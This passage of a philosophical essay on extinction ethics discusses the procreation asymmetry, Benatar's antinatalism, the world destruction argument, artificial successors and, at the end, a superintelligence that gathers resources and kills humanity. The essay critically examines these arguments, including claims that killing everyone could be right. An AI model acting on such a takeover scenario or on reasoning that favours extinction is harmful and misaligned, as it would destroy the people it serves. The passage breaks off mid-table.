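This is alarming when applied to Parfit's wars. Suppose the person who exists anyway is among the 1% who could survive. In D, she dies in the war and has no descendants. In G, she lives longer, which raises her lifetime well-being from 5 to 6, and has a descendant whose life is worth living. If adding people is neutral in this sense, we cannot say that G is better than D, even though saving her life would have made the outcome better if she had no descendants.

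Broome concludes that we should reject neutrality. He finds it compelling that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Others reject that principle instead, so they can accept that F is not worse than D. Broome also objects that the intuition of neutrality was attractive because it let us ignore changes in population when making decisions, as road planners do. We cannot ignore those changes if they can cancel other gains and losses.

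Greedy neutrality does help answer Nils Holtug's objection that the evaluative asymmetry favours extinction. Among the billions of people who would live if humanity continued, some would be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery would count against continuing, but the happiness of the others would not count in favour of it. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad, a principle that defenders of neutrality have reason to reject.

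He also has a direct argument. Suppose we could add two people to a world, each with a well-being of 1. According to the neutrality claim, leaving them out is not better than adding them. Now suppose that one would have −1 and the other 5. This seems better than 1 each, since the gain of 4 outweighs the loss of 2. So leaving them out is still not better than adding them, even though one would have a life not worth living. The asymmetry therefore doesn't imply that humanity should end because a few future people will be miserable. But it doesn't give us a reason to want humanity to continue, and it might even cancel other kinds of reasons.

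### The same cases as a matter of duty

The claim about duty does not lead to the same contradiction. Suppose that having no child is always permissible, and that it is wrong to have a child with a well-being of 1 if the same child could have had 2 at no cost to anyone. The verdicts on A, B and C are then as follows:

| Options available | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| A and B | A and B |
| A and C | A and C |
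| B and C | C |
| A, B and C | A and C |

When A and B are the only options, the couple may choose either. But two options can both be permissible without being equally good, so we need not conclude that A and B are equally good, or that B and C are.

Frick tries to explain why our duties have this structure. He attributes the difficulty to the idea that well-being is something to promote, so that we should bring about as much of it as possible. On that view, making an existing person happier and creating another happy person are two ways of doing the same thing. Frick observes that we do not treat other moral values this way. For example, we have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that there can be more just treatment.

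His positive argument starts from the thought that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. It runs roughly like this:

1. A person's lack of happiness is a moral concern only if her well-being matters.
2. Her well-being matters only because she matters.
3. She matters because of properties she has, such as the capacity to choose ends.
4. If she never exists, she has no properties.
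5. So if she never exists, her lack of happiness is not a moral concern.

Frick infers that we have no reason to create someone just because she would be happy, because if we did, failing to create her would be a moral concern.

This does not yet explain why we should avoid creating a miserable child, who also does not exist when her parents decide. Frick compares creating a child to making a promise. If I cannot walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise that I will, but being able to walk it does not by itself give me a reason to promise. The same pattern appears outside morality. A climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but having a working mask is not in itself a reason to climb it.

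Frick thinks that in each case there is a single reason with a condition inside it. Parents have a reason to ensure that, if they create a child, her life is at least worth living. They can comply either by having a child and giving her such a life or by having no child. If her life would inevitably be miserable, they can comply only by having no child, so they have a reason not to create her. If they can give her a good life, they can comply either way, and the reason does not favour creating her over having no child.

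So far this account considers only whether a life is worth living, and both B and C pass that test. To explain why B is wrong when C is available, Frick adds that people can meet most standards to different degrees. His example is a pregnant woman who can, with negligible burden to herself, undergo a procedure that will make her child very happy instead of moderately happy. She has a strong reason to do it, although the child would have a life worth living either way.

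Critics doubt both the argument and the analogies. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates acting for an individual's sake with acting for a reason that applies only if that individual exists. Parents who avoid creating a miserable child seem to act for her sake even though she will never exist, so one might ask why they could not also create a happy child for that child's sake. Aaron (2022) likewise rejects the inference from "reasons of beneficence are reasons to act for people's sake" to "there is no reason to create happy people", and argues that the analogies fail. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a different explanation of the asymmetry rather than rejecting it.

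Promising is an imperfect analogy, because a kept promise usually just gives someone what she was owed, whereas a happy life seems good for the person who has it whether or not anyone owed it to her. Anyone who already thinks happy lives are worth creating will see this as the difference that matters. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but they consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

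### When the options change

The verdicts in the table are consistent, but whether B is permissible depends on what else the couple could do. B is permissible if A is the only alternative, but wrong if C is available. Scheffler's prerogative worked similarly, and here too no single ranking combined with the maximising principle can give these verdicts.

This sort of dependence is often reasonable. If the only way to save one drowning child is to lose an arm, you may stay on the shore. If losing an arm would let you save two children, you may still stay on the shore, but if you do go in, you should not leave one behind for no reason. Likewise, the child in B can complain that her parents could easily have given her a better life, while in A there is no child to complain.

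The problem with the theory arises when the couple refuse C. Suppose a clinic opens that could raise their child's well-being from 1 to 2 for free, and they will not use it. Before it opened, they could permissibly have had the child. Now, given their refusal, their only permissible option is to have no child. The child would have been glad to be alive, and her absence benefits nobody, but the theory still implies that creating her is wrong and not creating her is permissible.

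The theory implies criticism of a generation that leaves its descendants modest lives when it could easily have left them better ones, but not of a generation that leaves no descendants. A defender can say that only the descendants with modest lives have a complaint. This explains the verdict, but anyone who shares Parfit's sense of what extinction would destroy will think that leaving no descendants is the greater failure.

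### Paradoxes about duties

Arrhenius (2004) argues in *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory* that the evaluative paradoxes return in a deontic form when we ask what people ought to do instead of how to rank outcomes. Some philosophers believe that this change of question makes the paradoxes disappear.

We can see how this might happen by using three outcomes from the earlier table. Suppose a government must choose between D, F and G, so that the well-being at stake belongs to citizens and not to the people who decide. The following judgments are each plausible:

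- D, with one person at 5, is wrong if G is available. In G the same person would have 6, and the additional person would have a life worth living. Choosing D would deprive a citizen of a benefit for nobody's sake.
- G, with people at 6 and 1, is wrong if F is available. F contains the same two people, who would have 4 each, which is more in total and equally shared.
- F, with two people at 4, is wrong if D is available. F makes the existing citizen worse off, and the only person who gains is someone who need not have existed.

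If all three policies are available to the government, every one of them is wrong, whereas in the case of A, B and C it was always permissible to have no child. The problem is no longer how to rank outcomes, since none of the three judgments is about which outcome is better.

One response is to accept that the government must do wrong whatever it chooses. That is hard to believe here, because no earlier promise or mistake created the dilemma. Another response is that D is wrong when G is the only alternative, but permissible when F is available too. Adding F makes G wrong, and perhaps an option that the government may not choose cannot make D wrong. This gives the government a permissible option, but it also permits the government to deprive a citizen of a benefit because a third policy is available, even if it has no intention of adopting that policy.

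Arrhenius has also proved several impossibility theorems, which show that no theory can satisfy all of a small set of compelling conditions on how to rank populations. As Thornley discusses in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, these theorems assume that one can get from any level of well-being to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Someone who denies this can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions. Thornley's own impossibility result, about risky prospects, does not depend on the assumption. The three-policy case does not depend on it either, but it depends on those three judgments about duty, and rejecting any one of them avoids the problem.

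### Losses other than well-being

A person who accepts the asymmetry can still care about extinction, because Being Extinct may be bad for reasons unrelated to the happiness of people who are never born. Frick, who accepts the asymmetry, argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities give it final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. The appropriate response to recognising this kind of value in something includes caring whether it continues to exist.

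This would explain why many people want humanity to last but do not want as many people as possible alive at any one time. Similarly, someone who loves a species of whale wants it to survive but doesn't have to want the seas to be full of whales.

One of the three difficulties Mogensen raises comes from greedy neutrality. If adding happy people can cancel the good of saving a survivor's life, it might also cancel the good of preserving humanity, and then we could not call survival better overall. This is a problem for the evaluative version of Frick's view, but not obviously for the claim that we have a reason to preserve humanity, because the absence of a reason to create happy people does not cancel a reason of another kind. Opposition to extinction is therefore easier to combine with the asymmetry if it is based on reasons rather than value.

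Another difficulty is that humanity may not be valuable on the whole. G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, but did not extend it to unjust institutions that have a few good features. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen adds that people have destroyed many other things worth conserving. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those that produced the great mass extinctions. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable species for their own sake has to count these losses against humanity.

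It also matters what final value requires of us. If a painting is valuable for its own sake, it is wrong to slash it for fun, but a passer-by does not have to spend twenty years restoring it. Similarly, the final value of humanity would give the laboratory director an additional reason not to release her pathogen. It would be harder to show that this value obliges people who do not want children to raise them.

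Knutzen identifies a different loss, which is that extinction would leave humanity with unfinished business. The phrase goes back to Jonathan Bennett, who denied that we have any reason to create people for the sake of their happiness but thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon. Bennett alluded to a duty to finish important business, though he ultimately regarded his attitude as a personal preference. Knutzen tries to show that this attitude rests on a reason others could share.

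Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, which something has if it is good for it to continue, from progress-value, which depends on getting closer to a worthwhile goal. The goal of science is to understand nature systematically, so extinction would end it before it was complete. He assumes that art has no such goal, so it can be good for art to continue but not for it to be finished. He does not count creating a just society as a reason to continue, because justice requires only that if there are people, their institutions should be just. Frick finds the same conditional structure in our reasons to make people happy.

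Knutzen separates progress from well-being by comparing a long future in which culture stagnates with a shorter one in which humanity achieves its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more well-being in total. The shorter one still seems more meaningful, and he thinks we have some reason to choose it.

He considers the objection that this would be pointless, like arranging people with lights into a beautiful pattern that nobody will see. He replies that people take part in science, care about it and find meaning in it, none of which is true of the pattern. This reply is fair while there are scientists who care, but weaker if we imagine later generations who complete physics out of habit and take no interest in the result.

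If Knutzen is right, how bad extinction would be depends on when it happens. Once humanity had finished all its worthwhile projects and had no new ones, extinction would no longer involve the loss from leaving projects unfinished. He accepts this, because he presents unfinished business as only one reason extinction could be bad.

James Fanciullo objected in 2024 to adding values like these to the value of future people's welfare. A future of a thousand miserable generations, the last of which completes physics, favours his view. Few of us would think an earlier extinction was a loss because it left physics incomplete, which suggests that the achievement matters only because we normally picture it as part of good lives. But Knutzen could reply that something may have value only in good lives and still add value to them. If two futures contain equally good lives but people complete physics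 in only one, welfare cannot explain a preference for that one. The dispute depends on whether we would still have that preference if we were certain that the discovery made nobody happier.

### Ranking futures without asking what to do

Mogensen treats all these proposals as possible reasons to rank one history above another, and sometimes reaches conclusions their supporters did not expect. Parfit assumed that the ideal goods favour survival because the highest achievements lie in the future. Mogensen points out that this ranks histories by their best achievements alone. If we rank them by average achievement, a long, mediocre future could make our history worse, as a film director's late failures may make his career less impressive than if he had retired early. On that view, it might be better for humanity to end sooner even if everybody in the longer future would be happy.

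We can assess this argument without knowing what anyone ought to do, but for the same reason it leaves much undecided. We cannot infer from a ranking by achievement whether people may have children whose achievements will be mediocre, how much the present generation must sacrifice for greater successors, or who must make the sacrifice. Mogensen also declines to say whether some beings have stronger protection than others against being harmed for the greater good, since that question concerns constraints, and we can rank outcomes without answering it.

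Frick's work challenges this separation. He accepts both the evaluative and the normative asymmetry, but he holds that the evaluative one is true because the normative one is. On his view, which of two outcomes is better depends on our reasons for bringing about one rather than the other under certain conditions. If so, we could not finish ranking outcomes before considering reasons for action.

In a later paper, which Mogensen discusses in a footnote, Frick applies this idea to outcomes like D, E and F. When only D and E are possible, E is not worse than D. But if F is also available, choosing E is unjust to the additional person, who gets 1 when she could have had 4, and Frick thinks this injustice makes E worse than D. He can hold that F is worse than D without contradiction, because the claim that E is not worse than D no longer applies.

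Mogensen replies that these outcomes need not result from anyone's choice. Suppose they are three ways the weather might affect a population, and nobody can influence the weather. Then E involves no injustice, and the original argument that F is not worse than D succeeds. Yet Frick thinks F is worse than D because everyone in F is worse off than everyone in D, and this is just as true when the weather is the cause. Frick could insist that unchosen outcomes rank differently from chosen ones. He would then have to say that if an asteroid and a government left behind exactly the same people with exactly the same lives, one result might be worse than D and the other not.

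## Outcomes judged better that it may be wrong to bring about

Most pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than a populated one, but that it would be wrong to kill people to bring it about. The best known, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that it is always wrong to have children, and that it would be better if humanity died out by no longer having children. The claim that having children is wrong is deontic and the other two are evaluative, but none of them implies that killing is permissible.

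### Benatar's asymmetry

Pain is bad and pleasure is good. But Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. For any person who might exist, this gives four verdicts:

| | If she exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

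Benatar explains in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) that the verdicts in the last column are comparative. The absence of her pain is better than the pain would have been, and the absence of her pleasure is no worse than the pleasure would have been. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. He concludes that existence is worse however much pleasure the life contains, which on this view means that even a long and happy life with one toothache harms the person who lives it.

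He argues that the asymmetry best explains things many people already believe, including the procreation asymmetry. It also seems odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not to avoid having one because it would suffer. Parents of a suffering child can regret, for its sake, that they created it, but people who chose not to have a child cannot regret that choice for the sake of the happy child they might have had. We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but not about the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

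Rivka Weinberg explains the procreation asymmetry more simply. She argues that only those who exist at some time have interests, so failing to create a happy child sets back no one's interests. Benatar replies that Weinberg considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties. If they obey a duty not to create miserable children, nobody exists to benefit, whereas if they obeyed a duty to create happy ones, somebody would. This reply is not decisive, because there is a reason to focus on breaches, which are the cases in which someone may have a complaint.

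Other critics argue that the conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry. Thaddeus Metz, who grants the asymmetry only for the sake of argument, says that we would also need to know how much pain and pleasure a life contains. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Benatar's argument does have a gap here. He treats pain as a disadvantage of existing and pleasure as no advantage, and infers that existing is worse overall. This assumes that something bad together with something neutral must be bad, a principle that defenders of greedy neutrality reject.

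If his conclusion stands, the ideal number of people is zero. Benatar says that even a single human being would have been overpopulation.

### Dying out without killing

Benatar distinguishes two ways for a species to end. In "killing-extinction", something kills its members until none remain. In "dying-extinction", they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He favours only the second for humanity, because killing people cuts their lives short, which is usually bad for them, and is wrong without a proper justification.

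This is consistent with the asymmetry, which compares existing with never existing and does not compare living on with dying. Benatar holds that no life is worth starting but that some are worth continuing. Someone who is already alive has an interest in future pleasures and can be deprived of them.

However, the badness of death cannot by itself explain why it is wrong to kill people to bring about extinction. Benatar calculates that if every couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants within ten generations. In his view, each of those lives is a serious harm. Killing everyone now would be terrible for eight billion people, but it would prevent the harm of every later life, and there would be far more than eight billion later lives if humanity would otherwise last a long time. Anyone who adds up these harms and accepts the maximising principle must favour the killing.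 To reject it, Benatar needs a constraint on killing as well as a view about how bad death is.

The same problem arises without any killing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, points out that if the better outcome determines the right choice, an antinatalist must call extinction obligatory and survival wrong. She accepts that premise only for the sake of argument. Without it, an antinatalist can say that survival would be worse and leave open what anyone must do about it.

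An acceptable extinction has to be voluntary as well as free of killing, so Benatar's distinction between killing-extinction and dying-extinction is not enough to separate permissible extinctions from impermissible ones. Secretly sterilising everyone would lead to a dying-extinction, but it would still wrong the people sterilised.

### Phased extinction

Benatar sees nothing regrettable in a future without people, but he worries about how humanity would become extinct. If everyone stopped having children today, the last generation would grow old with too few young people to support them. Below a certain size, a population also loses benefits that depend on numbers, such as company, which Eve would lack if she and Adam had no children and Adam died first.

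He therefore considers letting some births continue while the population shrinks. Each new person suffers the harm of existing, but makes life less bad for people already alive. He thinks this could be acceptable only if the aim is gradual extinction. Otherwise, each generation could create another to look after it, and the harm would never end.

The speed of the decline makes a large difference. In an invented example, an ordinary life does 10 units of harm to the person who lives it, and growing old without younger people adds 30. If births stop at once, 60 people in a generation of 100 live long enough to suffer the added harm. If births continue at a reduced rate, only the last five people ever born suffer it.

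| Plan | People still to be born | Harm to them | Extra harm to people now alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Each generation is half the size of the last | About 100 | 1,150 | 0 | 1,150 |
| Each generation is three quarters the size of the last | About 300 | 3,150 | 0 | 3,150 |

Someone who wants to minimise total harm should choose the plan that makes each generation half the size of the one before. The slowest plan is worse than stopping at once, because it creates so many people. Benatar's illustration uses a birth rate of about three quarters of replacement, but follows it for only one new generation. He acknowledges that a full assessment would have to include every generation up to the last.

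He also considers minimising the average harm per person, but finds this implausible because it would make twelve billion bad lives no worse than six billion equally bad ones.

Minimising total harm ignores how the harm comes about. In the second plan, people now alive impose 1,150 units of harm on others to spare themselves 1,800. Benatar compares this with forcibly taking a healthy kidney from one person because another needs it more. If people have an absolute duty not to bring anyone into existence, they must stop having children at once. If the duty is not absolute, they may break it only to prevent significantly more harm than they cause. The second plan would be permissible if the harm prevented had to be at least one and a half times the harm caused, but not if it had to be at least twice as much.

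Benatar considers both the total view and the view based on rights or duties plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as arguing that procreation is always impermissible, and he also uses "always" in his own abstract. If phased extinction is permissible, that claim needs an exception based on the interests of people who already exist.

His diagrams also treat the final people as one uniform group. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises this because access to the essentials of life varies enormously around the world. The last nurses and engineers would probably go wherever people could pay them, so the poorest might bear most of the suffering even under a plan that minimised the total. A contractualist would want to know the poorest people's objections before approving the plan.

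Torres (2020), in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, describes a position on which having children is wrong, but humanity's survival is valuable and extinction is a bad outcome to avoid. These claims are compatible if life-extension technology lets a last generation live indefinitely.

### The best possible world need not be good

Simon Knutsson, a Swedish philosopher who calls an empty world the best possible one, has a different reason for not calling it good. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own experiences, including the major successes that people call the high points of life, he finds relief or excitement but nothing above neutral. He would call a spa visit pleasant, but only in the sense that it involves less discomfort than usual.

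If he is right, well-being can never rise above zero. A world of contented people might come close to zero, and an empty world is exactly at zero, so no world could be better for those in it. But an empty world can be the best possible, in that nothing ranks higher, without being good, because zero is not a positive amount of well-being.

Many people will say that they have experiences above neutral. Knutsson thinks people can choose how to label their experiences, and that the disagreement may come down to fundamental judgements. He doesn't claim that these people are lying or misremembering. His answer is candid, but it makes the claim that nobody has such experiences a weak basis for telling others that their happiness counts for nothing.

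Knutsson (2022), in *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, a work in progress, asks what a person may do if they believe extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He discusses only moderate acts that are ordinary in public life, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence, or advising on whether a medical technology is worth a small risk to humanity. He sets aside killing everyone, forced sterilisation, infiltration and sabotage.

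He argues that acts like publishing a book or serving on an advisory board are generally permissible, so they are permissible for someone with his view of extinction unless there is a special reason why not. He finds no such reason. The motive can be concern for those who suffer most rather than hatred, and the person need not act in secret. The fact that the view is unusual does not make it wrong to express it or to give it some weight in a decision.

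He also considers a person who watches for asteroids for a living and believes that extinction would be less bad than survival. Despite this belief, she has a duty not to let an asteroid through, and Knutsson suggests that she can answer critics by saying that she does the job she is paid for.

The case for moderate acts is strong when they involve open argument, because colleagues and voters can correct a bad argument about asteroid funding only if they can see it. The case is less clear for an official who quietly gives extinction less weight than the public would. Knutsson replies that officials usually have some freedom to use their own judgement, though he accepts that democratic principles may limit it.

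### The world destruction argument

Negative utilitarianism, in its strict form, is the theory that the only thing we should do is minimise suffering. Critics say that it would require us to kill everyone if we could. According to Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory, on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, and many philosophers have repeated it. We can set it out like this:

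1. One outcome is better than another if and only if it contains less suffering.
2. Somebody could painlessly kill every sentient being, after which there would never be any suffering. Every other option leaves some.
3. An act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome.
4. So it would be right to kill everyone, and wrong not to.
5. But it would not be right to kill everyone.

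The first premise is an axiology that ranks an empty world as best, and the third is the maximising bridge principle. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so at least one of the other claims is false. Critics usually reject the first premise, but people have answered the argument in several ways.

| Reply | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Other things matter besides suffering | Premise 1 |
| Killing everyone would not minimise suffering in practice | Premise 2 |
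| People have a right not to be killed | Premise 3 |
| Killing everyone would be the lesser evil | Step 5 |
| A good person would never be disposed to do it | None of them |

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the first premise by replacing suffering with a wider account of frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* explains that he hopes this will prevent anyone from deriving a recommendation to kill. People's wish to live does count against killing them. But if we keep the maximising principle, we have to weigh their frustrated needs against those of everyone who would live later, which might outweigh them.

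Other changes to the axiology make no difference here. Knutsson praises a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by misery first and uses other considerations only to break ties. An empty world still ranks highest, because no world contains less misery.

Those who reject the second premise say that the killing would backfire. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in the space we left. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. Surviving humans might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, although they might spread it instead. Knutsson finds considerations on both sides. Even if the reply succeeds, it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on a forecast. Proof that life could never evolve again, for example, would remove one of the objections to the killing.

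A more direct solution is to limit what anyone may do to improve the world. Socrethics, a website about ethics focused on suffering, reports that some philosophers who worry about the totalitarian potential of negative utilitarianism add human rights as such a limit. They can then reject the third premise while keeping the first, and even while granting that the killing would have the best result. Benatar can give the same answer.

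Indirect utilitarians keep all three premises but recommend against thinking in utilitarian terms from day to day. They say we should train ourselves to recoil from murder, because people who recoil from it usually bring about better results. Knutsson observes that this leaves the standard of rightness unchanged. By that standard, killing everyone would still be the right act if it had the best result, even though a well-trained person would not do it.

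Finally, somebody could accept step 4 and call the killing a lesser evil. Knutsson thinks this may be the strongest defence open to a negative utilitarian. He compares it to putting down an injured animal, or to a police officer shooting a person who is about to attack the public. But putting down the animal ends its own suffering, and the officer shoots the attacker. Killing everyone would mean killing people who want to live and have attacked nobody, to prevent what would mostly be the suffering of others.

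### Killing and replacing everyone

Knutsson's main aim is not to defend negative utilitarianism but to show that traditional utilitarianism has the same trouble. Traditional utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering, and judge an act right if it leads to the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. He asks us to imagine that somebody could kill everyone on Earth and replace us with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines whose total well-being would be slightly greater. He calls this case Suboptimal Earth. With invented figures, it might look like this:

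| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let humanity continue | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 150 | 80 | 70 |

A negative utilitarian must choose the second option and a traditional utilitarian the third, so neither may let humanity continue. A negative utilitarian would condemn the third option because it doubles the suffering. Dale Jamieson described a similar objection in 1984, but Knutsson says that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since, while continuing to cite world destruction against negative utilitarians.

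If everyone lived blissfully apart from some mild and brief suffering, a negative utilitarian would have to kill them all to prevent that suffering. A traditional utilitarian would have to kill everyone even in a world without suffering, if their replacements would be a little happier. Knutsson finds the second result more objectionable, because we often accept killing to prevent something terrible but rarely, if ever, to create something better.

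Knutsson doubts that replacing everyone with happier beings is far less feasible than just killing them. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen lethal enough to kill everyone would be extremely hard to make. The most likely way to kill everyone may be an advanced AI, which could then create vast numbers of sentient beings. He doesn't claim to have settled which theory is more likely to recommend killing in real life, only that critics of negative utilitarianism have not shown that it is the more likely one.

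He concludes only that somebody choosing between the two theories needs a reason other than world destruction to prefer the traditional one. But the parallel also suggests that the fault lies in the maximising principle, which the two theories share. They disagree about whether happiness has any value, and often about whether extinction would be bad, yet both permit killing everyone in some circumstances. Changing the axiology again would only change those circumstances, unless we built the prohibition on killing into the ranking itself, as consequentializers do.

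### Artificial successors

Some philosophers have recommended replacing humanity, though not by killing people. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources. Its principle is that we have a strong moral reason to provide a much better world for future generations if we would sacrifice comparatively little. This bridge principle is less demanding than maximising. It might support having no more children, at least for those who would not much mind, but it does not support killing people, because they would lose everything they have.

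The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö also thinks that humans should step down if wiser and happier beings can take our place, and he imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Knutsson, who translates the passage, notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual replacement in mind. The robots' happiness might make the result better, but whether it also gives anyone a reason to speed up the replacement by force depends on what else we believe about killing.

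In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, and we had enough warning, they think we should build humanoid robots to carry on some of what is valuable about us. Each robot might learn the memories, character and habits of a particular person, and an algorithm would select the traits that suit the robots' new society, such as an aversion to harming others.

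These robots might not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would still preserve part of the value we would otherwise lose. They could behave morally, even if not from moral motives, and might one day restart life from chemicals, bringing back beings who can feel.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world without consciousness would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as unconscious sleepwalkers, even if we wrote great books or played the piano superbly. He also imagines a world of machines that keep advancing science and culture while no conscious being ever notices. If we see little value in either case, we have little reason to build unconscious successors for their own sake. Their potential to restart life is a separate reason to build them, and it depends on how likely they are to succeed.

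Erler also worries that planning for successors might divert effort from preventing extinction, though he concedes that some insurance is reasonable because prevention may fail. Knowing how valuable the robots would be does not settle how people should divide limited resources between the two.

Torres linked the 2024 article to "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objected that the article does not recommend extinction. He and Lavazza argue only that if extinction is coming anyway, leaving successors would be better than leaving nothing. This defence is fair, because planning for an event does not amount to recommending it.

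### Who counts as human

Machines that replaced every biological person could count as humanity's continuation under a definition as broad as Bostrom's. The definition we choose can change whether we call an event human extinction, but it doesn't change what happens to anyone.

| How biological humans end | Extinction on a narrow definition? | Extinction on a broad definition? | Does anyone wrong the people alive? |
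|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody kills them all, and nothing succeeds them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody kills them all, and machines succeed them | Yes | No | Yes |
| They freely have no children, and nothing succeeds them | Yes | Yes | Not obviously |
| They freely have no children, and machines succeed them | Yes | No | Not obviously |

We can add successors to Torres's graph by letting *S* be the value of their lives and achievements. If somebody kills everyone and machines take over, a further-loss theorist might put the badness of the result at *hN* + *L* − *S*. If the successors are happy and finish our sciences, *S* might be as large as *L*, which would cancel the further loss but leave *hN*, the badness of the deaths. If *S* were larger than *hN* + *L*, the result would be better overall than if nobody had died, even though the killer would have murdered eight billion people.

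A villager could reasonably reject a principle that let somebody kill her and replace her with a happier neighbour, even if the neighbour was biologically human. Her objection would therefore hardly be weaker if the neighbour was a robot who counted as human under a broad definition.

The case is different if she survives. Erler calls an extinction "benign" if the species disappears but its members survive by becoming members of a new, posthuman species. Suppose a machine copied the villager's mind and the copy really was her. Then nobody would have died, and *h* would be much smaller or zero. Whether the copy is her depends on disputed claims about personal identity and machine consciousness, not on the meaning of "human". If the copy is only a replica, she is dead. Even if it is her, somebody who transferred her without asking would have made an enormous decision about her life for her.

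### Can the prohibition give way?

Anyone who thinks that an empty world or a world of happier machines would be better, but that nobody may kill to bring it about, relies on a constraint against killing. They then have to say whether that constraint has exceptions. Suppose it has none, and a fanatic who has stolen the laboratory's pathogen will release it unless the director kills one innocent villager. The director must refuse, and everyone will die, including the villager.

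To avoid this, many people would allow exceptions to the prohibition when enough is at stake. Benatar describes non-absolute rights in the same way: the stronger the right, the more harm we must prevent before we may infringe it. But a threshold that depends only on the amount of harm is most likely to be met in discussions of extinction, where the amounts are largest. Suppose a pro-extinctionist believes that 100 trillion people will live if humanity continues, and that each of their lives will contain as much net badness as one early death. Killing the eight billion people now alive would prevent 12,500 times as much harm as it inflicted. A threshold of a thousand times would permit him to kill everyone. His estimate falls short of a threshold of twenty thousand times, but he could meet that one too by raising his estimate of future harm.

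He would have strong practical reasons not to act. His forecast could be wrong, his plan might fail and still cause immense pain, and people who calculate that they should murder everyone have probably made a mistake. But these reasons do not explain why the killing would be wrong if his figures were right.

Another kind of threshold depends on what the killing is for. Perhaps the director may kill one person to save others from death, but nobody may kill to prevent births or to make room for happier beings. This rule would let her give in to the fanatic but would forbid both world destruction and Suboptimal Earth. It also fits Knutsson's observation that killing to prevent something terrible is easier to accept than killing to create something good.

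The pro-extinctionist can object that some of the people whose births he wants to prevent will suffer horribly, and that their pain will be as real as ours. Defenders of this threshold could answer that he would be killing people who do not threaten those future victims, including children and people who will never have descendants. But the defenders allow the director to kill the villager, who does not threaten anyone either. To distinguish the two killings, they may have to rely on the fact that the villager will die anyway, or on a difference between rescuing people and preventing them from existing.

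This threshold also restricts people who want humanity to survive. In one hypothetical case, a disease has made everyone infertile, and the only cure requires killing one villager for her bone marrow. Without the cure, nobody alive will die early, but no more children will be born. A further-loss theorist with a threshold based on how much is at stake would let the doctors kill her to save humanity's whole future. If the prohibition on killing can be overridden only to save lives, the doctors must let humanity die out, even if they are certain that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen.

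## Extinction caused by artificial superintelligence

In most of the cases so far, people release the pathogen, fail to launch the rocket or stop having children. In Torres's 2025 article, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) ends humanity, so it is less clear whose conduct to judge.

Torres imagines a human-level AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more capable than we are. It processes information millions of times faster than a human brain, so a person reaching for the plug would seem to take centuries. Almost any final goal would give it reason to protect itself and gather resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). Within a week it kills everyone by means no human could understand, then uses the atoms in our bodies. Torres doubts the arguments that anything like this will happen, and asks only how we should judge it if it did.

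### Three scenarios

The article then describes three ways an ASI could cause extinction. In the first, it convinces everyone of Benatar's view that being born is always a harm, so people stop having children and humanity dies out over 120 years. In the second, it attacks with drones or synthetic pathogens while disabling farming, finance and government. In the third, it kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning.

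The verdicts below on whether extinction would be bad are Torres's or follow from the article's definitions. The last column adds verdicts on whether it would be wrong, which the article mostly leaves out.

| What the ASI does | Equivalence | Further-loss | Pro-extinctionism | Does anyone act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
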